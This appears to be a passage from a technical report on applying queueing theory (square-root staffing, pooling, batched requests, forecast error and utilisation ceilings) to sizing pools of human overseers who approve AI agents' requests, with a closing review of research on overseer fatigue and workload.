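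The theorem guarantees a shorter average wait after a merger, but some departments may wait longer. Suppose two departments each have a load of 10, one with 15 overseers and the other with 11. Their mean waits are 3.7 seconds and 2 minutes 3 seconds. After they merge, the mean wait is 4.3 seconds for everyone. The manager of the better-staffed department might object, although its mean wait rises by only 0.6 seconds while the other department's falls by nearly 2 minutes.

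The condition on arrivals excludes agents that stop while they wait, and Smith and Whitt say that counterexamples with such agents are easy to construct. Answering one of these agents sooner also lets it ask again sooner. Suppose one overseer serves ten badly configured agents that each ask for help again as soon as they get an answer. Another overseer serves a department that sends four three-minute requests an hour, which wait 45 seconds on average. If the two overseers share one queue, every request from that department joins behind at least ten others and waits 13 and a half minutes or more on average. The badly configured agents take nearly all the extra capacity, getting 36 answers an hour instead of 20. The effect is very small with agents that work for hours between requests, but it is a good reason to keep agents on trial out of the main pool.

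### When separate queues meet a target more easily

Smith and Whitt also warn that a shorter mean wait doesn't guarantee that fewer requests will wait longer than a given limit. For example, Cao, He and colleagues (2020), in *To Pool or Not to Pool*, simulated a call centre with 100 servers, 60 incoming calls a minute and an average call of two minutes. That is a load of 120, so the centre keeps up only because callers hang up, after waiting four minutes on average. In one version, all callers joined a single queue. In the other, each server had a separate queue, and every new caller joined the shortest.

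| | One shared queue | A queue for each server |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who have to wait | 99.6% | 52.5% |
| Served within 20 seconds | 37.0% | 55.4% |
| Callers who hang up | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| Mean wait of a caller who never hangs up | 44 s | 61 s |

Separate queues look much better on the two measures that call centres like to use as targets or that theorists study, and worse on the other two. The servers do almost the same amount of work in both cases, but the waiting is divided differently among callers. With separate queues, about half the callers reach a free server and don't wait, while almost all the rest wait about two minutes for one earlier call to finish.

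The effect also occurs in centres that aren't overloaded. Cao and colleagues note that when the load is close to the headcount, as under the square-root rule, sending each request to the shortest queue makes the probability that a request waits approach zero as the pool grows. With a shared queue, that probability would approach a value between zero and one. A manager judged by the share of requests that wait could therefore improve her figures by splitting the queue, without reducing the average agent's wait. For a pool of overseers, the mean wait or the share of requests that miss a real deadline is a safer measure.

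Cao and colleagues suggest separate queues where customers are patient and can't see each other being served out of turn, but they don't claim that either design is better in general. AI agents fit that description quite well, though a two-minute wait behind another request could still be too long for an urgent action.

### Short and long requests in one queue

Smith and Whitt's condition that handling times have the same distribution is essential. In their counterexample, two servers have separate queues, and each is busy half the time. One gets frequent short requests and the other gets rare long ones. Each has an average of one request waiting or in progress. If they instead share one queue and take requests in order of arrival, the average number waiting or in progress grows without limit as the long requests become longer and rarer.

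Suppose one overseer at the insurance company approves payments. She gets ten requests an hour, each taking three minutes. Another investigates suspected fraud and gets one case every two hours, each taking an hour. Each overseer has a load of 0.5. The table gives exact results for two separate queues and for one shared queue, assuming exponential handling times. In the second row, investigations take five hours each but come a fifth as often, so the load stays the same.

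| Investigation takes | Approvals wait, separate | Investigations wait, separate | Average over all requests, separate | Everybody waits, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 min | 1 hour | 5.7 min | 8.6 min |
| 5 hours | 3 min | 5 hours | 5.9 min | 39 min |

Approvals have to wait when both overseers are investigating, which happens about 9% of the time. While one works on a case, there is a one-in-three chance that another case arrives before she finishes. With five-hour cases, once both are busy it takes two and a half hours on average before either is free, and about 25 approvals pile up.

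Investigations gain a great deal from sharing, and a company that cared mainly about fraud might accept the longer wait for approvals. But the company can get most of both advantages by changing the order of service. Smith and Whitt point out that a manager who is free to run a merged pool as if it were still two can do at least as well as before. She could let the fraud investigator take approvals when he has no case, while the other overseer never takes investigations. Approvals would then wait less than they do now, and a case that arrived in the middle of an approval would wait an extra three minutes on average. Approvals wait longer in the counterexample because all the work goes through a single first-come-first-served queue, not because the overseers help each other.

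Harrison and Zeevi (2004) analysed this kind of control for large pools in *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Heavy Traffic Regime*. In their model, a single pool of N servers handles several classes of customers who differ in handling time, patience and the cost of making them wait. The spare capacity needed for a given quality of service is still of the order of √N, so a mixed pool needs a single square-root margin for all classes together. Under the best policy, at most one class has to queue at any moment, and which one depends on how many customers of each class are present.

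Harrison and Zeevi derived the limit behind this informally, without a full proof. They also assumed that a server can stop serving a customer at any point and another server can resume without any loss, which they admit is unreasonable in most settings. An overseer who takes over a half-finished fraud case, for example, would have to read much of what the first overseer had already read. They cite a proof, for a similar model, that forbidding such interruptions makes a negligible difference in very large pools. This is reassuring for a pool of 1,000, but it is little evidence about a pool of two.

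### Overseers with different expertise

Often no single overseer can answer every kind of request. An overseer who knows motor claims may not be able to judge medical ones, and training every overseer in every kind of claim is expensive. The company could instead teach each overseer one additional kind.

Mazzuchi and Wallace (2004), in *Analyzing Skill-Based Routing Call Centers Using Discrete-Event Simulation and Design Experiment*, tested this idea on a simulated call centre with 60 servers and four types of call. Calls took ten minutes on average, and up to ten callers could wait. Each type was the main skill of 15 servers. In successive versions, each server could handle one, two, three or all four types. The total loads were 48, 54 and 66, the last of which was more than 60 servers could handle.

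At every load and on every measure, servers with two skills did almost as well as servers with all four. With a load of 54 and unlimited room in the queue, merging four separate teams of 15 into a single team of 60 would cut callers' average wait from four minutes to about half a minute.

Having two skills per person helps so much because of how Mazzuchi and Wallace distributed them. They divided each team of 15 into three groups of five, and each group had a different one of the other three call types as its second skill. So 30 people could take each type of call, and when one type was unusually busy, all three other teams could send help. Those teams could in turn draw on the others. If all the motor specialists had learned medical claims and all the medical specialists motor claims, those two teams would have formed a single pool of 30, separate from the other two teams.

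The main assumption is that a server is as fast at her second skill as at her first. *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing* also found large benefits from a little flexibility when handling time doesn't depend on the type of call or on who takes it. Overseers who are slower outside their speciality add to the load whenever they help out. They may also make more mistakes, which neither simulation included.

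A company could instead leave most overseers with their own agents and have a few people who go wherever the queue is longest. Xu (2011), in *On the Power of Centralization in Distributed Processing*, an MIT thesis supervised by John Tsitsiklis, studied this arrangement for computer servers. A large number of stations each receive their own random stream of tasks. A share p of the total processing capacity always serves the longest queue, and the rest is divided equally among the stations. As utilisation ρ approaches 100%, the average queue at a station grows like

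1/(1 − ρ) if p = 0, and ln(1/(1 − ρ)) ÷ ln(1/(1 − p)) if p > 0.

The logarithm grows far more slowly. Xu's exact formula for how queue lengths are distributed across a very large number of stations gives these average queues:

| Share of capacity that goes to the longest queue | 90% utilisation | 99% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 99 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 24 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 9.6 |

Sending help to the longest queue works well because it stops very long queues from forming. At 99% utilisation with a fifth of the capacity shared, practically no station has more than 14 tasks waiting. Xu's simulations of 100 stations agreed well with the formula.

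However, the improvement is dramatic only near full utilisation. At 90% utilisation, sharing a twentieth of the capacity shortens the average queue by about two fifths, which still leaves a bad result of five requests per overseer. If all the capacity were shared, the formula gives an average queue of zero. Floating overseers are useful to a company that can't pool its staff, but they are a poor substitute for pooling if it can.

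### What a change of overseer costs

The calculations so far assume that a request takes the same time to handle in a shared pool as in a separate one. Overseers who work for one department get to know its agents, customers and usual mistakes. In a company-wide pool, they would have to look up some of this each time.

A small increase in handling time can cancel the gain from pooling. The 140 overseers in ten separate pools could, as one pool with β = 1, carry a load of 129 instead of 100. Pooling therefore saves staff as long as it lengthens the average request by less than 29%, or about 52 seconds on a three-minute request. For ten pools with a load of 100 each, the limit is about 7%, or 12 seconds. For ten pools with a load of 1,000 it is 2%, which is four seconds. Apart from rounding, the limit is roughly

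β(1 − 1/√k)/√R

A company with several hundred overseers in each department should therefore have a good reason before it merges the teams, because reading one unfamiliar paragraph could take more time than the merger saves.

Memory of a particular case is harder to preserve. If an agent asks a second question about the same claim, the overseer who answered the first would probably be quicker. But a follow-up assigned at random reaches the same overseer only 7% of the time in a department of 14, and just under 1% of the time in a pool of 110. Splitting the pool into departments therefore does very little for continuity, and a manager who wants it has to assign each agent to one overseer.

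Personal assignment makes requests wait much longer or requires many more overseers. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare servers who each have their own queue with a group that shares one, at the same load per server. For example, if each overseer looks after 64 agents that each send a three-minute request every four hours, she is busy 80% of the time and requests wait 12 minutes on average. If ten such overseers shared their 640 agents, the mean wait would be 37 seconds. When an overseer works alone, the share of requests that have to wait also equals the share of time she is busy. To keep that share at 24%, as in the 110-person pool, the insurance company would need more than 400 overseers working alone.

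A cheaper compromise is to send a follow-up to the previous overseer if she is free and to anyone else if she isn't. This helps less in a more efficient pool, where she is less likely to be free. Any given overseer is free 29% of the time in the pool of 14, but only 9% of the time in the pool of 110. When she is busy, the agent could wait for her to finish, which takes another three minutes on average if nobody is ahead of it. The agent gets its answer sooner from a new overseer unless the new one needs longer than that to read the history. Waiting may still be cheaper if overseers' time is worth much more than the agent's.

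Queues for individual servers have some advantages. Cao and colleagues suggest that a server who can see who is waiting for her could look at their background information in advance. They also cite findings that servers in emergency departments and supermarkets work faster when they have their own queues.

None of these models includes the time an overseer needs to pick up someone else's case, so the company has to measure it. It can compare how long follow-ups take when they happen to reach the previous overseer with how long they take when they reach someone new. If a third of requests are follow-ups and a new overseer needs an extra minute for each, the average request takes up to 20 seconds longer than it would if every follow-up reached the previous overseer. At a load of 100, that adds 11 overseers' worth of work, far less than the 300 or so extra people that personal assignment would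 require.

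## Requests that arrive together and other departures from the model

Most of the headcounts so far used √R to measure how far the work strays from its average. That is correct in the standard model, where requests arrive independently of one another. More generally, let σ be the standard deviation of the number of overseers who would be busy if the pool had an unlimited supply of them. The rule is then

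s = R + βσ

Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues call this behaviour universal. Many models that differ in their details share it, provided the margin is a multiple of the natural fluctuations in demand.

When an assumption of the standard model fails, σ may still grow as the square root of the load, and the manager then has to correct the size of the margin only once. If σ grows faster, a margin that suits her present fleet will be too small for a bigger one, even if she scales it with the square root of the load.

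### Handling times that are not exponential

If requests arrive independently at a constant rate, σ is still √R even when handling times are not exponential, because the number of busy overseers in an unlimited pool has a Poisson distribution whatever the distribution of handling times.

Handling times do affect the queue once it forms. Gamarnik and Momčilović showed that for large x, the probability that more than x√s requests are waiting is roughly

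e^(−2βx/(c_a² + c_s²))

Here c_a is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the times between requests, and c_s is that of the handling times. Both are 1 in the standard model, which gives e^(−βx). With β = 1, a queue that is √s requests longer is then 2.7 times less likely. If all requests take the same time to handle, the factor is 7.4. If the standard deviation of handling times is twice their mean, the factor is only 1.5. The manager would then need β = 2.5, a much bigger margin but still a multiple of √R, for the probability of long queues to fall as fast as in the standard model.

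It took more than thirty years to prove all this in general. Unless handling times are exponential, a full description of the pool must include how long each overseer has been working on her current request, as well as the number of requests present. Reed found the limit for the queue's movements over time in *The G/GI/N queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2009), and *On many-server queues in heavy traffic* (2010) extended such results to pools that are not close to full use. Gamarnik and Goldberg then showed that the long-run queue is of order √s if handling times and the times between requests have a finite moment of order 2 + ε, which is slightly more than a finite variance. In *The Limit of Stationary Distributions of Many-Server Queues in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2016), Aghajani and Ramanan proved under further conditions that the long-run distribution converges, which settled a question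 Halfin and Whitt had left open in 1981. Their limit comes from a process with infinitely many dimensions, so there is no general formula as simple as g(β). A manager whose handling times are far from exponential should simulate her pool to find β.

Handling times can have infinite variance. An overseer might approve most requests within a minute but occasionally spend days on an incident. This can be modeled with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of requests that take longer than t falls as t^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. Li and Goldberg proved that even then the queue grows no faster than √s. But very long queues become much more likely, because the probability that more than x√s requests are waiting falls only as e^(−Cx^(α−1)), where C is a constant. In the standard model, if a very long queue has a probability of one in 1,000, a queue twice as long has a probability of roughly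 one in a million. With α = 1.5, a queue would have to be four times as long to be that rare.

Extreme variation in the times between requests matters more, because it changes the power of s in the margin. If those times have a Pareto tail with index α, the queue and the margin needed to control it can both be of the order of s^(1/α). For α = 1.5 and a pool of 10,000, s^(1/α) is 464, while √s is 100. A fleet that often stops sending requests for long periods might produce this pattern.

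### Unequal overseers and impatient agents

The standard model also assumes that all overseers work at the same speed. Qin's doctoral thesis, *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018), covers pools in which each server has a fixed speed drawn at random. It builds on a square-root rule that Atar derived for such pools in 2008.

Suppose the standard deviation of overseers' speeds is 20% of the mean. For 110 overseers, the standard deviation of their combined speed is 0.2 × √110, or about two average overseers. If the load is 100, the margin is ten overseers, so chance differences in who is hired can easily move the effective β from 1 to 0.8 or 1.2. By the formula for g, the delay probability would be 31% or 15% instead of 22%. The variation in combined speed grows as the square root of the headcount, just like the margin, so the form of the rule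 doesn't change.

A thin margin is riskier, and with β = 0.2 about one such pool in six would be too slow to keep up with its load. Qin likewise found that a pool can end up in any of the three regimes, depending on the speeds drawn. A manager who has measured her overseers' speeds can avoid this risk by adding them up instead of counting people.

How requests are assigned also matters. Qin found that when customers can give up waiting and each new one goes to the server who has been idle longest, more unequal server speeds cause more customers to leave. Fewer may leave if the fastest free server takes each customer. That rule is doubtful for overseers, since the fastest may not be the most careful.

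When agents can give up waiting, the staffing margin still grows with the square root of the load, as the discussion of automatic denial explained, but the delay probability changes. If an agent's patience is exponentially distributed with the same mean as the handling time, requests leave at the same rate whether they are waiting or being handled. The number of requests present then has the same distribution as it would with unlimited overseers. In large pools, the normal approximation therefore gives the right delay probability, although it underestimates that probability when agents never give up. The delay probability is lower partly because some agents leave without an answer.

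### Batches of requests

The assumption most likely to fail in a pool of overseers is that requests arrive independently. Hundreds of agents running the same software may all stop at once when a website changes its login page or an update introduces a fault.

Suppose requests come in batches of b, and the batches arrive independently of one another. In an unlimited pool, each request from a batch that arrived a time t ago is still in progress with probability p = e^(−μt). The number still in progress therefore has a binomial distribution, and the mean of its square is bp + b(b − 1)p². Because batches arrive as a Poisson process, the variance of the total number in progress is the batch rate, λ/b, times the integral of this mean square over all ages t. The integral of p is 1/μ and that of p² is 1/(2μ), so

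σ² = (λ/b) × (b/μ + b(b − 1)/(2μ)) = R(b + 1)/2

For a load of 100 and batches of 20, the variance is 1,050, so one standard deviation is 32 overseers instead of ten, although the average amount of work is the same.

This calculation assumes that handling times within a batch are independent. If they are all equal, every request in a batch occupies an overseer until the whole batch finishes, and the variance rises to Rb, which would make σ 45 in the example. Requests about the same fault probably take similar times, so the true σ may lie between 32 and 45.

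The effect of batched requests on a growing fleet depends on whether the batches grow too. The table's figures are for agents that each send a three-minute request every four hours on average, with independent handling times.

| Agents | Load | σ, independent requests | σ, batches of 20 | σ, batches of 0.2% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 11 | 36 | 36 |
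| 100,000 | 1,250 | 35 | 115 | 354 |

With batches of 20, the margin must be 3.2 times as large as for independent requests, but it still grows as the square root of the load. If the batches grow with the fleet, ten times as many agents soon need ten times the margin, and the economy of scale disappears. This happens because the number of batches stays the same, so adding agents doesn't help average out the fluctuations in load.

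A rare fault that affects many agents at once can create more requests than an ordinary margin of overseers can clear quickly. If a fault stops 5% of 10,000 agents at the same moment, it creates 500 extra requests. The square-root rule with β = 1 gives 137 overseers for a load of 125, and the 12 spare overseers need about two hours to clear those requests. With a million agents, the same fault creates 50,000 extra requests, and the margin of 112 overseers needs about 22 hours.

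Keeping enough overseers on duty for such events would be expensive. Software that recognises a shared fault could instead combine the 500 requests into one, so that a single overseer could answer them all, but a wrong answer would then reach all 500 agents.

### Remote help for driverless cars

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) develops a staffing method for large batches of jobs, using the example of a centre where remote operators help driverless cars. When a car meets a situation it can't handle, which the industry calls a disengagement, a computer simulates many possible versions of the next few moments. Each version goes to an operator, who chooses or draws a path for the car, so that the car has a response ready for whichever version happens. A single car therefore creates a batch of jobs, and bigger batches make it safer because they cover more possibilities.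 The mathematics also applies to large batches that arise in other ways, such as many cars failing together.

In their model, the average batch size and the number of operators both grow in proportion to a number n, while the batch arrival rate stays the same. (Halfin and Whitt let the arrival rate grow instead.) Batches may arrive in any pattern, and handling times may have any distribution. The limit theorem shows that, as n grows, the number of jobs present divided by n comes to behave like the water level in a reservoir, which jumps when a batch arrives and then drains smoothly.

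Suppose handling times are exponential and there are h operators per unit of n. Below the level h, every job has an operator, and a level of x falls at rate μx. Above h, every operator is busy and the level falls at the constant rate μh. Differences in handling time average out in a large batch, so the level falls predictably between arrivals. Only the timing and size of the batches remain random, and making the batches bigger doesn't average those out. If every batch doubles in size, the headcount must double too.

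To choose h, Daw and colleagues assume that batches arrive as a Poisson process and set a limit on the share of time P that the level is above h. Let a be the load per unit of n, and let m be the average level during the time it is below h. Operators must on average be as busy as the load requires, so

a = hP + m(1 − P), which gives P = (a − m)/(h − m)

Below h, the reservoir follows the same equation as it would with unlimited operators. One can therefore calculate m from the simpler unlimited system, try values of h until P is small enough, and multiply that h by n. A stricter version requires enough free operators to start every job in an arriving batch at once.

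They applied the method to a fleet of driverless taxis in New York, each driving 70,000 miles a year. They used the disengagement rate that GM Cruise reported for San Francisco in 2018, one every 5,205 miles, and assumed that each job takes a minute and that P is at most 0.1%. Their graph shows how many operators are needed for batches of about 100, 250 and 500 jobs as the fleet grows. The number rises more slowly than the fleet, but batches of 500 always need exactly twice as many operators as batches of 250. With 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 need no more operators than putting a safety driver in each car would.

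That is a weak form of efficiency. With these inputs and a twelve-hour shift, 1,000 taxis have about two disengagements an hour. If they come in batches of 500, about 16 operators would be busy on average, but close to 1,000 might have to be on duty. A larger fleet uses the operators better because batches come more often.

The paper also gives headcounts for all traffic in ten American metropolitan areas that appear too low. For New York, the operators' reported utilisation implies a load of about 23.7 times the batch size, with a standard deviation of 3.4. A limit of 0.1% corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so the paper's own normal approximation gives a headcount of about 34 times the batch size. The published figure is 27.1, at which all operators would be busy more than a fifth of the time. The comparison with safety drivers still holds, because even 34 times a batch size of 500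 is only 17,000 operators for an area with 9.3 million vehicles. But a manager shouldn't copy these ratios, nor rely on disengagement rates from 2018 to estimate how often robotaxis request help today.

### When the forecast is wrong

A mistaken forecast affects all requests at once, so it acts like a batch that grows with the load. Suppose the arrival rate differs from the forecast by a random amount, and c is its coefficient of variation. The error in the load has a standard deviation of cR, and adding its variance to that of random arrivals gives

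σ² = R + c²R²

The second term is larger once c exceeds 1/√R. This threshold is 10% at a load of 100 and 1% at a load of 10,000, so large pools need much better forecasts. With c = 5%, σ is 11 instead of 10 at a load of 100, and 510 instead of 100 at a load of 10,000.

*Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, 2010) proved that when c is far above the threshold, a manager can ignore random fluctuations and staff for the forecast error alone. She chooses the headcount so that the load exceeds it with a probability determined by the costs of staff, waiting and lost customers. The margin is then proportional to cR. In one example, the load could be anywhere between 200 and 400, and the costs made the right probability one quarter. The method gave 350 servers, and the true optimum was 351. When the load was known to be exactly 300, the method gave 300 servers,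 but the optimum was 316, close to the load plus its square root. Using 300 raised the total cost by 3%.

Real forecast errors may fall between these two cases. If the standard deviation of the load grows as some power of R between ½ and 1, the margin grows as the same power. Bassamboo and colleagues cite a 2009 thesis by Maman, who found powers above ½ in data from real services. Pooling doesn't protect against an error that all departments share. If every department sends 5% more requests than expected, so does the company, and one pool needs as much extra staff as ten separate pools would in total. Updating the forecast with the morning's counts, or keeping a few people on call, is likely to cost less than staffing permanently for the worst case.

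The square-root rule can handle changes in demand during the day if they are predictable. For each time t, the manager calculates R(t), the average number of overseers who would be busy if the pool were unlimited, and schedules R(t) + β√R(t). Jennings, Mandelbaum, Massey and Whitt extended the rule to such demand in 1996. Because R(t) includes work that arrived earlier and is still in progress, it lags behind the arrivals by about one handling time. The lag hardly matters for three-minute requests, but if hour-long fraud cases arrive fastest at noon, the company needs the most investigators at around one o'clock.

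### A test for the request log

A manager can check for batches and forecast errors by counting the requests in many windows of equal length and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. For independent requests at a constant rate, this variance-to-mean ratio D is 1. With 100 windows, chance alone can easily produce anything between 0.7 and 1.3. A ratio well below that range means requests are more regular than random ones, perhaps because agents ask on staggered timers. A ratio well above it means the square root of the load understates the fluctuations.

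Comparing windows of different lengths helps to separate the two causes of a high ratio. If requests come in batches of b, D equals b for windows of any length. If the arrival rate varies from day to day, D is 1 + c²m, where m is the average count per window, so D is higher for longer windows.

Suppose the insurance company gets 2,000 requests an hour, a load R of 100, and D is 6 in hourly counts taken at the same time each day. The company repeats the count with five-minute windows. If D is still 6, the requests come in batches, and σ is √(100 × 7/2), or about 19. If D drops to about 1.4, the rate is varying with c = 5%, and σ is about 11. The formula for batches, σ² = R(D + 1)/2, holds for exponential handling times even when batches differ in size, so the company doesn't need to know the sizes.

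The variance-to-mean ratio of arrivals in real services can be very high. Bassamboo and colleagues give a year of data from a European bank's call centre, which received an average of 943 calls between 8 and 10 on Monday mornings. The standard deviation was 26.5% of the mean, compared with 3.3% for a Poisson process, so the ratio was about 66. They suggest an uncertain arrival rate as one explanation, but a year of Mondays also includes holidays and seasonal changes that a good forecast would anticipate. A manager should therefore measure how far the counts differ from the forecast, not from the yearly average.

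The test can't detect a fault that hasn't happened. A month without a widespread failure may give a ratio close to 1, even if the next software update stops a twentieth of the fleet. To account for such failures, the manager has to use records of past incidents or simulate a failure.

She should also repeat the test as the fleet grows, using windows of the same length. If the number of agents doubles and D stays at 6, the margin still grows as the square root of the load. If D roughly doubles too, the margin must grow almost in proportion to the number of agents.

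## How busy overseers can be before their judgement suffers

Under the square-root rule, overseers in larger pools get less rest. With 13 overseers for a load of 10, each has an average of 54 seconds between three-minute requests. With 395 overseers for 30,000 agents, utilisation is 95% and the average pause is just under ten seconds. The pause equals the handling time times the safety margin, divided by the load R. Since the margin grows only as √R, the pause shrinks as 1/√R.

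The main objection to using the rule for oversight is that its model doesn't account for whether the answers are right. Suppose the 395 overseers stopped reading and approved every request after ten seconds. The load would fall from 375 to about 21, and the rule would give a headcount of 26. Waits would be short and costs low, but the oversight would be worthless. An agent carries on after a wrong approval, unlike a caller, who may well ring back after a bad answer. How serious the objection is depends on how much people's judgement changes when they are busy.

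### Busy hospitals

Hospitals record both how busy their staff are and what happens to patients. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied two services at an American teaching hospital. The first was patient transport, whose staff made 17,000 trips averaging just under 13 minutes. When their load (the share of staff who were busy) rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time. But after four hours with the load ten percentage points above the shift's average, trips took about 0.9% longer.

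The second service was heart and chest surgery, with 2,740 patients. Load was the share of beds in use, which averaged 78%. When it was 10% higher, patients went home about 20% sooner. However, each extra percentage point of load sustained for a week lengthened later patients' stays by about 2%. By these estimates, a unit that went from 78% to 88% full would at first shorten stays by 22%, but patients admitted after a week at that level would stay only about 2% less than usual. A manager whose overseers work faster on a busy morning therefore shouldn't count on them to keep up that pace.

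The sustained load also affected patients' safety. After a week at ten points above normal, the risk of dying in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 0.4 to 4 points. The load during a patient's own stay had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital.

Bed occupancy is only a rough measure of how busy staff are, and deaths after surgery are very different from mistaken approvals. Kc and Terwiesch also measured overwork against each service's own average, so a manager can't tell from their results which level of utilisation is safe. But the results are a reason to track utilisation over a whole shift or week as well as by the hour.

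*Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that as hospital occupancy rose, patients' stays first lengthened, then shortened, then lengthened again once staff could no longer compensate by working harder. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals it examined up to $138 million over 23 months. Cao and colleagues cite findings from emergency departments and supermarkets that shared queues can also slow people down.

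The hospital result closest to an approval decision comes from *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement* (Powell, Savin and Savva, 2012), which found that when a trauma doctor's workload rose, a smaller share of the patients they discharged had "high-severity" status. Savin said in a talk that this status brings the hospital 27.8% more money on average, and that differences between patients did not explain the drop. A plausible reason is that busy doctors spend less time finding and recording complications. A busy overseer could likewise spend less time looking for reasons to refuse a request, which would only shorten the queue.

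### The 70% limit

A common figure for how busy people should be comes from research on operators who each supervise several drones. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. They take this from three earlier studies and don't test it in their own experiment. The 70% figure is therefore at best a starting point for approvals, borrowed from other work.

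The experiment measured why drones had to wait. Twelve people, nine of them with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a change of plan, and the other had 13. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator was doing nothing and hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

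The Erlang C formula includes only the waits for a busy operator, since it assumes that a free server starts on a request at once. Cummings and Mitchell started from a similar formula for how many drones one person can control:

drones per operator = (time a drone can work alone ÷ time the operator needs to help it) + 1

If waits are ignored, the predicted number of drones that one operator can handle is 1/p in the finite-population model, where p is the share of its time that an agent would spend getting help if it never waited. Adding the measured waits to the time for help lowered this prediction by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software did for the operator. Only three people tried each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

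Unnoticed problems should matter less for approvals, because an agent that stops and asks puts its request in front of someone. They matter more if overseers must also catch agents that go wrong without asking. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* tested this kind of monitoring on its own by having 24 people watch between three and nine simulated driverless vehicles. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person could supervise ranged from two to 12. The study, carried out at Coventry University, concluded that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. That result can't be converted into a utilisation or used to set a limit for people who answer requests.

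A queueing model can include these effects if someone measures them. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings made the delay from inattention depend on how busy the operator was. Their simulation then reproduced the experimental data more accurately and made better predictions for other combinations of vehicles.

Very low utilisation isn't necessarily safe either. Cummings and Mitchell note that people with too little to do also lose track of a situation, because they become bored and complacent. A manager who doubled her staff to be careful might end up with less attentive overseers.

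### People who review AI agents

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 had already found ways to review less. Hardly any watched an agent while it worked. Some read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it, while others relied on the code passing its tests or skimmed the result for anything odd. Some simply trusted the agent when the work was in an unfamiliar programming language or library. Others were much stricter, and one said he read and approved every line.

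These developers were experienced and most used agents daily, so the shortcuts aren't just beginners' mistakes. But interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, or whether people use them more when they are busy. An overseer in a shared pool might do worse than these developers, because she knows less about the task and won't have to live with the result.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. Because the workshops aimed to design better software for overseers, they show how such a pace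 feels but not how many wrong grades overseers miss.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that overseeing agents gradually destroys the abilities overseers need. People who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention, and people who no longer do the underlying work forget how to judge it. This is a position paper that draws on decades of automation research but has no experiment of its own. If the claim is right, lower utilisation solves only part of the problem. An overseer who has approved 500 harmless requests in a row may approve the next one out of habit, even after a minute's rest.

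In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list the time available among the conditions for effective oversight, but they don't say how much is enough. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

### Adding a ceiling to the rule

None of these studies measured how many bad requests people approve when they are busy 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. There is good reason to think that sustained overwork does harm, but the manager has to choose the limit herself. Once she has chosen a maximum utilisation ρmax, it is easy to add to the rule. Keeping R/s at or below ρmax requires at least R/ρmax overseers. The headcount becomes

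s = the larger of R + β√R and R/ρmax

In a small pool, the square-root margin already keeps utilisation below the ceiling. The ceiling takes over at the load where the two expressions are equal:

R + β√R = R/ρmax

Subtracting R from both sides and dividing by √R gives β = √R × (1 − ρmax)/ρmax, so

R = (βρmax/(1 − ρmax))²

For β = 1 and a ceiling of 85%, this is (0.85/0.15)², or about 32. The table shows other ceilings, with β = 1 and each agent sending a three-minute request every four hours (r = 0.0125).

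| Ceiling | Load where it takes over | Number of agents at that load | Overseers for 10,000 agents | Overseers for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.4 | 440 | 179 | 536 |
| 80% | 16 | 1,280 | 157 | 469 |
| 85% | 32 | 2,570 | 148 | 442 |
| 90% | 81 | 6,480 | 139 | 417 |
| None | – | – | 137 | 395 |

Keeping overseers busy no more than 85% of the time requires 11 extra overseers at 10,000 agents and 47 at 30,000. The 85% ceiling is only an illustration. The drone researchers' 70% ceiling would require 42 extra overseers at 10,000 agents and 141 at 30,000.

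Above the crossover, the number of overseers grows in proportion to the load, so larger groups no longer need fewer overseers per agent. Each overseer serves at most ρmax/r agents, which is 68 here instead of 80. Pooling groups that are already above the crossover saves almost nothing. Merging ten pools with a load of 100 each would save three overseers, compared with 68 under the square-root rule alone.

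In effect, the ceiling moves a large pool into the quality-driven regime, where hardly any requests wait. With 148 overseers for 10,000 agents, just under 3% of requests wait, compared with 21% when there are 137 overseers. The manager no longer needs to choose β very carefully, since any value up to about 1.97 gives the same 148 people. For a large pool, the important decisions are then how long a proper review takes and how busy overseers may be, and queueing theory doesn't determine either.

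A utilisation ceiling can also be misleading if overseers respond to pressure by reading faster. If 137 overseers cut their reviews from three minutes to two minutes 45 seconds, their utilisation drops from 91% to 84% with no new hires. This is another reason to measure handling times when nobody is in a hurry.

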